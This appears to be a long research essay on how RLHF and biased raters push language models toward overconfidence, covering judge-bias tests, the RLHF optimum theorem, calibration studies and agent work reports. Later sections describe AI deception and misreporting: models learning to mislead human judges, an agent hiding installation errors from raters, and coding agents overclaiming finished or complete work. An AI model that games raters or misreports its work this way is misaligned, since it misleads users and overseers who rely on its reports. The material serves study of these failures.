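Preference data consists mostly of whole answers, where a hedge is one feature among many. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested the effect of assertiveness on such answers. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a language model make the worse answer sound surer and the better one less sure, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model then kept only the pairs in which the better answer was still better, leaving 351. For each judge, the researchers counted how many originally correct verdicts the rewriting reversed.

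| Judge or reward model | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Llama) | 6.3% |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Qwen) | 7.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion (Llama) | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4% |

Prometheus, the most easily swayed, is a small model fine-tuned for judging. General-purpose models did better. Reasoning at length before answering didn't clearly reduce this bias. Kimi K2, which doesn't reason this way, had fewer verdicts reversed than o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

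Three of the reward models also appear in the tests by Fein and colleagues, where they lost between 30% and 37% of their correct verdicts when a hedge was added. On whole answers, the two Skywork models lost only 6% or 7%. A longer answer gives a reward model more evidence of quality, so tone probably affects its verdict less. The tests also differed in that one added "undoubtedly" to bad answers and the other added "I'm not entirely sure" to good ones. Most models that preferred plain answers to hedged ones also preferred them to strengthened ones.

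For the steadiest judges, some of the reversals are probably noise. Across all 12 biases that Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested, rewriting or rearranging the pairs turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 of its wrong verdicts into correct ones. A judge whose verdicts change at random with the wording would show reversals without favouring confidence.

The strongest judges in the table date from 2025, and frontier models have improved a lot since then. Stronger judges were generally less swayed by tone in these studies, so current ones may well do better when one answer is clearly right and the other wrong. That may not help when two answers are equally good, since GPT-4o-mini identified the right answers in almost every case and still chose the firmer one.

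## How training turns a rating bias into overconfident models

A reward model's preference for unhedged answers affects users only when a developer uses that model to train an assistant. How much the assistant changes depends on the size of the preference, how strongly the developer optimises for reward, and how the assistant wrote before training. Shapira and colleagues derived this relationship for an idealised version of RLHF. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but their theorem covers any bounded measure of an answer, including whether it sounds assertive.

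### Why training raises a rewarded behaviour

The training objective weighs reward against a penalty for straying from the starting model. The assistant that does best on it gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right]$$

Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. No other assistant does better, because for any assistant $\pi$ the objective equals

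$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right)$$

and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same.

Now let $g$ be 1 if an answer sounds assertive and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the average of $g$ is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the average before training gives the theorem:

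$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The averages and the covariance on the right are over the starting model's answers. The assistant becomes more assertive exactly when its assertive answers already tended to have a higher exponentially weighted reward. For a yes-or-no feature, the change simplifies to

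$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the starting share of assertive answers, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among them, and $m_0$ is the average among the rest.

The theorem applies whatever causes the covariance. If assertive answers are right more often and the reward model scores right answers higher, training will make the assistant more assertive even if raters don't care about tone. A rise in assertiveness after RLHF therefore doesn't by itself show that raters were biased.

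### From a 60% preference to a 98% habit

Suppose raters pick the assertive one of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the other answer has a reward of $r=0$, then $e^{r}$ is 1.5 for the assertive answer and 1 for the other.

If a model starts out assertive half the time and the optimization strength is $\beta=1$, then $m_1=1.5$, $m_0=1$ and $Z=1.25$, so the assertive share rises by $0.25\times 0.5/1.25=0.10$, to 60%. In general, training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by $1.5^{\beta}$, which is 7.6 at $\beta=5$ and 57.7 at $\beta=10$.

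| Assertive share before training | After, $\beta=1$ | After, $\beta=5$ | After, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

In the first row, at a training strength of 1, the assistant sounds assertive as often as raters preferred assertiveness. Stronger training makes it sound assertive almost all the time, even though the raters' preference is still mild.

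Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that already behaves almost uniformly changes little, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. A model that is assertive 99% of the time has almost no room to become more so. A model that is assertive 1% of the time also barely changes under light training, but under heavy training $m_1$ grows enough to outweigh the small $p(1-p)$, and the share of assertive answers reaches 37%.

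Training can remove most of a model's hedges while changing only a small share of its answers. If a model hedges 10% of its answers and the same 0.41 gap favours unhedged ones, training at a strength of 5 cuts hedging to 1.4%. That is a drop of less than nine percentage points, but it removes about six in seven of the model's hedges.

The size of the reward gap matters as much as the strength of training. With the gap of 0.12 estimated from human preference data, the same training would cut hedging from 10% to 5.7%. With the gap of 5.9 that OpenAssistant's reward model showed on short openings, a training strength of only 1 would cut it from 10% to 0.03%. If that larger gap also applied to whole answers, the reward model would have contributed far more to the loss of hedging than the raters did.

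### What the theorem leaves out

The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and can adjust the answers to each question separately. Real training stops before the optimum, and changing a network's behaviour on one question affects its behaviour on others. Shapira and colleagues also assume that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can represent any pattern.

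They relax this last assumption in a further theorem, which gives a lower bound on the reward gap when the reward model predicts raters' choices imperfectly, provided that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The gap is at least the raters' average log-odds in favour of the behaviour, minus $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average prediction error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a 60% preference for assertive answers guarantees a positive gap if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. For a 53% preference, the limit is about one point. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a bias of the size seen in preference data will survive into the reward model, since other patterns in the data could outweigh it or enlarge it.

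Average preferences can also mislead about what training will do. Suppose 90% of assertive answers beat a plain answer 60% of the time, and the other 10% contain a glaring error and lose 99% of the time. Assertive answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of plain answers because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many mild wins. Extremely light training would make the assistant slightly less assertive. But at a training strength of 1, the share of assertive answers rises from 50% to 57%, and at 5 it reaches 87%. Training soon makes the answers with glaring errors so rare that they can barely lower the assertive share further, while it keeps increasing the probability of assertive answers whose faults nobody noticed.

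A reward that favors assertiveness can also affect answers without further training, when developers generate several and show the user the one with the highest reward. If the answers differ only in tone and half are assertive, the chosen answer is assertive 75% of the time with two answers and 94% of the time with four. Real answers also differ in content, which would often decide the choice, so tone would have a smaller effect.

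To test their prediction on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

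The result supports the theorem's prediction about direction, though the theorem allows few other outcomes once the reward favours a behaviour. The experiment also shows that a reward tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, and that such tilts are common for agreement, but it didn't measure tone.

### How a firmer tone becomes worse calibration

Training does harm when it makes an assistant sound surer regardless of how likely its answers are to be right. An assistant that sounds surer isn't necessarily overconfident, because it might also be right more often.

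Suppose a model faces two equally common kinds of question. It always answers the first kind correctly and sounds assertive in 80% of those answers. It answers the second kind correctly 20% of the time and sounds assertive in 20% of those answers. The model is right 60% of the time overall and 84% of the time when it sounds assertive, so its tone is a useful guide to whether an answer is correct. Suppose it is then trained at a strength of 5 with the 0.41 gap, and raters notice no errors, so reward depends only on tone.

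| | Before | After, $\beta=5$ | After, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive on questions it knows | 80% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Assertive on questions it mostly gets wrong | 20% | 65% | 94% |
| Assertive answers that are right | 84% | 68% | 61% |
| All answers that are right | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model is as accurate as it was before training, but its assertive answers are now hardly more reliable than its answers overall. It became more assertive mainly on the questions it gets wrong, because it was already assertive on the others. If raters noticed errors, the reward for accuracy would offset part of this effect, and training might also make the model right more often.

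In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in actual models, using the models' stated numerical confidence. They tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to an identical copy. Both models in the main test consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its original pair. One was a conventional reward model, and the other was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model but still yields an implicit reward for each answer.

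Both models normally favoured the better answer of a pair. When the researchers gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer far more often, even though the scores were random and unrelated to quality. This bias resembles the one Fein and colleagues found with hedged phrases, although a number is a much less natural way to express confidence in conversation.

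Leng and colleagues designed these tests to explain a pattern they had already seen when they asked four models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models formed two pairs, each with a version from before preference training and one from after it. One pair used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm, and the other used DPO. The confidence scores were spread across the scale before preference training and bunched at the top afterwards. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Llama 2 and Command, which came from different developers.

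### Why the calibration figures point both ways

Leng and colleagues also trained two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested them on six sets of questions. Each model answered every set both directly and after writing out its reasoning, giving 12 comparisons per model. The researchers conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration but generally improves accuracy.

Their figures support the second half of that claim better than the first. Llama 3's accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but its calibration error fell in nine. Mistral's calibration error rose in most comparisons, usually by less than two percentage points.

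Calibration error can fall without the model expressing more doubt. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Both errors are close to the gap between the model's accuracy and 100%, so it was probably expressing near certainty before and after, and its calibration improved because it was right more often.

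Calibration worsened more consistently when some training prompts asked for confidence scores. In a variant of PPO, the researchers asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts but did not correct the reward model's bias. Llama 3's calibration error was higher after training than before in nine of the 12 comparisons.

The variant's confidence scores also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the starting model reached 0.61 for direct answers to science exam questions, ordinary PPO reached 0.65 and the variant reached 0.50. For direct answers to mathematics and object-counting questions, the variant was at exactly 0.5, and its calibration error equalled 100% minus its accuracy. A model that claimed 10 out of 10 confidence for every answer would produce the same figures.

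The contrast between the two kinds of training fits the theorem. A reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can affect only answers that state a score, and ordinary PPO training rarely produces such answers. The reward model could still reward firm wording, but Leng and colleagues didn't count hedges, so their calibration figures don't show whether it did. Their strongest result is therefore that a biased reward model can make stated confidence meaningless when developers train directly on answers that include it.

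In practice, $\beta$ corresponds only loosely to the training settings. Leng and colleagues initially weighted the penalty for leaving the starting model at 0.01 for Llama 3 and 0.05 for Mistral. The inverses of these weights give $\beta$ values of 100 and 20, which would make a model almost certain to give the higher-reward answer even when the reward gap is tiny. But training made a single pass over 20,480 prompts at a very low learning rate, so it probably stopped far short of the optimum. The $\beta$ values in the worked example describe how far training has gone, so a developer can't find them in a configuration file.

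### When training makes wrong answers harder to catch

If RLHF rewards whatever convinces raters, it could also make false answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write Python programs, then compared each with its pre-RLHF version.

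For the stories, the model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

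The judges were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. They judged answers from both versions to 250 questions per task without knowing which version each answer came from, and no one saw the same question twice. The readers had three minutes and access to the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

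The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that both versions got wrong, and the share of all their verdicts that were mistaken.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted: before | After | Mistaken verdicts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitated judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
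| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. With the first reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-way choice, which is worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so they didn't put in less effort.

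Wen and colleagues read the answers and the judges' comments to find out what had changed. The trained model's false arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence looked more credible. In one case, the judge cited made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote denser, less readable code with fewer separate functions, and its faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote. Firmer wording could have helped the arguments persuade judges, but it can't explain the programming result, and the researchers didn't vary tone separately.

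The researchers also tested rewarding models for being correct instead of for satisfying an imperfect judge. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A challenge to the story experiments

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The story passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to roughly 480 before showing them to the model in training. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. In these conditions, an assistant can't learn to answer correctly and can earn more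 reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with three main changes. They gave the full story to both the assistant and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the assistant reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original.

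To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but went back to the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. The assistant then did little better than chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Lack of information explains why the assistant didn't improve, but it doesn't fully explain the original decline, which disappeared with a newer model that reasoned first.

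Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as standard practice.

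The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, because a competent developer would normally give the reward model the document that a question is about. But the design fairly imitates raters who can't check what they read, and confidence matters most with such raters. Even the human judges had only three minutes, while the average story, at about 3,700 words, would take around a quarter of an hour to read. The experiment is still good evidence that training against an uninformed judge produces more convincing errors.

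The programming result has held up better, although around 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and the 384-token cap on answers may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the programming experiment, the version with imitated judgements, or any of the tests with people. The size of the effect on human judges in a corrected set-up is therefore unknown.

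### Grading that rewards guessing

Overconfidence could also come from how developers score answers, not only from preference training. When they train and compare models on questions with known answers, they commonly award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the scoring rule from the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with the penalty $k$ set to zero. Under this rule, any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

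A model that faces four options and has no idea which is right can expect 0.25 points from guessing. Suppose training can't teach it the answers to questions it hasn't seen, only whether to guess. If it starts by guessing half the time, the same exponential weighting raises its guessing to 78% at a strength of 5 and to 92% at 10. This happens even if no rater prefers a confident tone.

Accuracy-only grading affects models differently from rater bias. It discourages abstaining but not hedging, because a grader who looks only for the word "Canberra" gives full marks to "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain". A model trained this way might guess constantly and still hedge its guesses, so the loss of hedges needs another explanation, such as a preference for unhedged text. The two causes overlap when an AI judge does the grading, because some judges mark correct answers wrong for being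 hedged, as GPT-4o did in the EMBER test.

The two causes would also produce different results in Wen and colleagues' additional test. If grading on accuracy were the main source of convincing errors, the model rewarded for correctness should have misled people about as often as the others, and it didn't. But the judges could never receive an honest "I don't know", so the test can't show how much that grading encouraged guessing.

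### Sharpened probabilities and imitated answers

Leng and colleagues note that earlier research, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, found that models trained with RLHF tend to be overconfident. A possible reason is that training sharpens the model's output probabilities, concentrating them on fewer answers. This affects which answer the model gives, regardless of the wording around it.

The theorem explains how sharpening could happen. Suppose a model answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, and the reward model scores Canberra slightly higher, by 0.41. At a strength of 5, the trained model answers Canberra 92% of the time, which is an improvement on this question. On harder questions, the reward model may give the higher score to whichever answer sounds more familiar. If that answer is right only 60% of the time, the trained model's 92% is far too high. Sharpening is therefore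 more like amplification acting on the choice of answer than a competing explanation.

The two effects can still occur separately. A model could choose Canberra 92% of the time but begin every answer with "I think", or it could divide its answers evenly between two cities and state each one flatly. Only the second behavior would mislead a reader who sees a single answer.

Some overconfidence is present before any preference training. Leng and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that had been trained only on written examples. When it answered mathematics problems directly, it was right 12% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.86. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 98%. People who write example answers usually know the subject and state the answer plainly, so a model that imitates them can pick up their certain tone without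 acquiring their knowledge. Where developers use other chatbots' answers as examples, the model may also pick up a tone that those chatbots acquired through RLHF.

Imitation can't fully explain the overconfidence, because stated confidence bunched further towards the top after preference training in both model pairs that Leng and colleagues compared. Zhou and colleagues' counts of hedges in the GPT-3 family also changed direction only after RLHF. The evidence fits a sequence in which imitation first makes models confident and preference training then removes much of the remaining doubt. No experiment has yet measured how much each stage contributes in a large model.

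### Calibration in 2026

The newest measurements, from the 2026 studies *Wrong with Confidence* and *CalibraRL*, show that models are still overconfident but don't establish why. Both studies found high error rates, which suggests that their questions were difficult, so they probably overstate how often a current assistant misleads people about everyday matters. Their results can't be compared directly because one study classified wording and the other used numerical confidence.

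Neither study shows how much of the overconfidence comes from preference training. That requires comparing the same model before and after the training, and companies seldom release the earlier version of their largest models. Leng and colleagues could make the comparison because they used open models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are much smaller and less accurate than the leading assistants of 2026. A more accurate model has less room for overconfidence on questions it can answer, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to hedge more on questions it can't.

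## Confident closing summaries and overstated conclusions

Confident wording may raise ratings most in the last few lines of an answer. Long answers and task reports usually end with a summary of the conclusion or the work done. The summary is short enough for every rater to read, and it comes just before they choose a score. It also states the result, which raters care about most. When the answer comes from an agent (an AI system that edits files, runs commands or searches documents on its own), the summary often describes work the rater never saw.

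Raters can check a claim about Australia's capital in seconds, but to check the sentence "All tests pass" in a closing summary, they have to open a log or run the code. They therefore probably reward overclaims, meaning statements stronger than the underlying work supports, more often in closing summaries than elsewhere. This is an inference from how people judge other texts, and nobody appears to have measured it directly.

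### Whether the ending counts for more

According to the peak–end rule, people remember an experience far more by its peak and its end than by its length. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. Another trial added half a minute in which the water became slightly warmer. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

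No published study seems to have tested the rule on preference annotation. The nearest evidence comes from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that talk with the public. According to *Sounding Board* (2018), a paper about one of the entrants, Amazon's platform asked users at the end of a conversation how they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5, about speaking with the chatbot again.

*Tartan* (2018) describes a competition chatbot whose conversations could end in two ways. If Amazon's software detected that a user wanted to leave, the chatbot had to stop at once. Other parting words triggered a goodbye script, in which the chatbot asked whether the user wanted to stop and exchanged a few pleasantries. Conversations that ended with the script got higher ratings. The team attributed this to the script because they could find no other difference between the two groups, but they hadn't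 assigned the endings at random. The result is also weak evidence about confident conclusions, because it compares a polite ending with an abrupt one.

The rule may not apply to annotators, because they often read a record of somebody else's experience. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read conversations in which an assistant guided users through practical tasks, and tried to rate each one as the user would have. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. An ending that improves a user's memory of a conversation might have much less effect on an annotator. Closing summaries could still matter more than other passages, because a hurried rater may read nothing else carefully.

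### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what RLHF teaches an assistant when raters see only part of what it did. In their main example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. A failed CUDA installation normally produces an error there, but the agent can add a few characters to the command to discard any error message. It can also skip CUDA altogether. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

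Suppose a rater scores a visible failure at −5, a skipped installation at 0 and a hidden failure at −9 (these numbers are invented). If the rater thinks there is a 30% chance that a missing log entry hides a failure, the log's expected score is 0.3 × (−9) = −2.7, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. A successful installation produces the same log either way, so discarding errors doesn't lower the agent's score when the installation works. Hiding errors therefore raises the agent's expected score until the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. In simulations with artificial raters, Lang and colleagues' agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

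Their general result follows from a short calculation. Let $J(\pi)$ be how good the work of assistant $\pi$ really is on average, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ how good it looks to raters who see only part of it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

where $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which raters overrate the work and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which they underrate it. RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Now suppose the assistant that looks best isn't the one that is best. Compared with the truly best assistant, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger. Raters must therefore overrate its work more, underrate it less, or both.

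Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an assistant looks better because raters overrate it more, and overjustification when it sacrifices quality to stop raters from underrating it. In their example of overjustification, a suspicious rater leads an agent to print a long log of a successful installation, which the rater would have preferred not to read. Raters who distrust closing summaries might similarly lead an agent to list every step it took, making the summary too long instead of overstated.

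The theory doesn't cover written summaries. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the computer, so the agent can suppress an error message but can't falsely write that the installation worked. They mention false reports as a further problem, giving the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and wrongly tells them that the savings are growing. Applying the theory to closing summaries is therefore an inference. An agent that writes its own report has more control over what the rater sees, which should make inflation easier, but raters may learn to discount such reports, as people do with other unverified claims.

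### One coding job with two endings

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode. The agent tested the plugin in isolation, with a mock client in place of the real program, and it initialized in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it hung.

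The two closing paragraphs below are invented, but both describe that work. An overstated version might read:

> The startup problem is fixed. I rebuilt the plugin and tested it, and it initializes in 19 ms, so it will now start normally in OpenCode.

A faithful version might read:

> I rebuilt the plugin, and it initializes in 19 ms when tested alone with a mock client. I haven't started it inside OpenCode yet.

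The faithful paragraph contains no "maybe" or "I think". It is as firm as the other paragraph about what happened, but it describes the job as unfinished. A rater who reads both without running the plugin has an obvious reason to choose the one that describes a finished job, even without any preference for a confident tone.

Yang and colleagues suggest that evaluators also include an over-hedged report on the same work, such as one that says only that some changes may or may not have helped. This report would contain no false claim, but it would omit the successful test, which the user needs to know about. An evaluator who rewards only the absence of false claims would encourage agents to write reports like this.

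### When an overclaim pays

A simple model shows how often raters must check summaries before honesty pays. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to real raters. Suppose an agent hasn't finished a job. If it claims to have finished and nobody checks, it earns 1. If a rater catches the overclaim, the agent loses $k$. An honest report of partial work earns $u$, whether or not anyone checks it. When raters check a share $q$ of summaries, the overclaim earns on average

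$$(1-q)-qk = 1-q(1+k)$$

which is more than $u$ when

$$q<\frac{1-u}{1+k}$$

With $u=0.6$ and $k=1$, overclaiming pays if raters check fewer than 20% of summaries. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Reward for an honest partial report ($u$) | Penalty for a caught overclaim ($k$) | Overclaiming pays if raters check fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 10% |
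| 0.3 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5% |

Raters who mark down admissions of incomplete work lower $u$, the reward for an honest report, so they have to check more often to make honesty the better-rewarded choice. A developer can raise $u$ or the penalty for a dishonest report instead of checking more.

The model assumes that every check succeeds, but raters under-detect errors in assertive text. If a check catches only half of overclaims, raters in the first example must check 40% of summaries instead of 20%. If it catches one in ten, overclaiming is still rewarded more than honesty even when they check every summary.

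Raters may also check confident summaries less often, just as Sah and colleagues' participants bought less feedback on confident advisers. Those participants bought feedback about 13% of the time for confident advisers and 32% for unconfident ones. If raters checked summaries at the same rates, the checking rate would be below the 20% threshold for a confident overclaim but above it for a hesitant one. The rates come from a different task, so they show only that tone could make the difference.

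Training could amplify a small reward advantage for overclaiming. If raters check 10% of summaries, an overclaim earns 0.8 on average and an honest report earns 0.6. With that gap of 0.2 and a training strength of 5, the odds of overclaiming on an unfinished job rise about 2.7-fold.

An agent could also avoid the choice by finishing the job, and on easy jobs it usually will. Longer jobs are harder to finish, but claiming success on them takes no more effort. The model therefore predicts more overclaiming on long, difficult jobs whose results are hard to check.

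### Summaries that generalize too far

A conclusion can also be too strong even when the AI system has done what the user asked. Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced pain in 40 adults over six weeks. A chatbot that summarises this as "The drug reduces pain" leaves out the number of patients, their ages and the length of treatment. The summary contains no emphatic words, but a reader will take it as a claim about patients in general.

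*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

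Preference ratings could have contributed to models leaving qualifications out of summaries. A summary without qualifications is shorter and sounds more conclusive, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters often miss inconsistencies even when they have the source text in front of them. But Peters and Chin-Yee compared finished models, so their results can't show at which stage of training the problem arose. Models also learn from headlines and press releases that generalize in the same way, and any summary has to leave something out. The lower accuracy of newer models doesn't settle the question, because they differ from older ones in data and size as well as preference training.

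### False claims of completed work

An agent's report is easier to test than a scientific conclusion because researchers can compare it with a record of the agent's actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this with twelve models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked each model to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief and report how it had scoped its review. The five tasks included a security audit, a check on whether payment software was ready for release, and a review of mathematical proofs. The collections had between 100 and 519 files and were small enough for every model to take in at once.

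The researchers counted a file as read if the agent, or a helper agent it started, had seen at least one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An AI judge, given the list of unread files, sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews into three groups. The table shows the percentages for some of the models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Agent admitted the gap | Agent didn't mention the gap | Agent claimed a complete review |
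|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Models differed in how they misled the reader. Grok 4.6 seldom claimed a complete review but usually said nothing about the files it had missed, while Claude Opus 5 always either admitted that it had missed files or denied it. Within the same family, more capable models were not more honest about incomplete reviews. In a separate experiment, the researchers required six models to delegate part of the work to helpers. The agents then read more files, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out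 of 600. But among the reviews still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

The false claims hid serious defects that the researchers had planted in the files, such as a service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers at least knew the review was incomplete.

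Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims, so their rates don't apply to agent work in general. Yang and colleagues studied something closer to everyday use, comparing 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers with the records of the preceding work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). These claims could come anywhere in a report, and some were minor, such as a wrong count of unfinished tasks.

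Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, though it had usually done some real work. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to an online repository and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place. A rater who saw the passing tests would have had good reason to believe the report. Resolving such a problem took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded work by the agent. Since the sample includes only problems that users noticed, it may underrepresent the overclaims that are hardest to spot.

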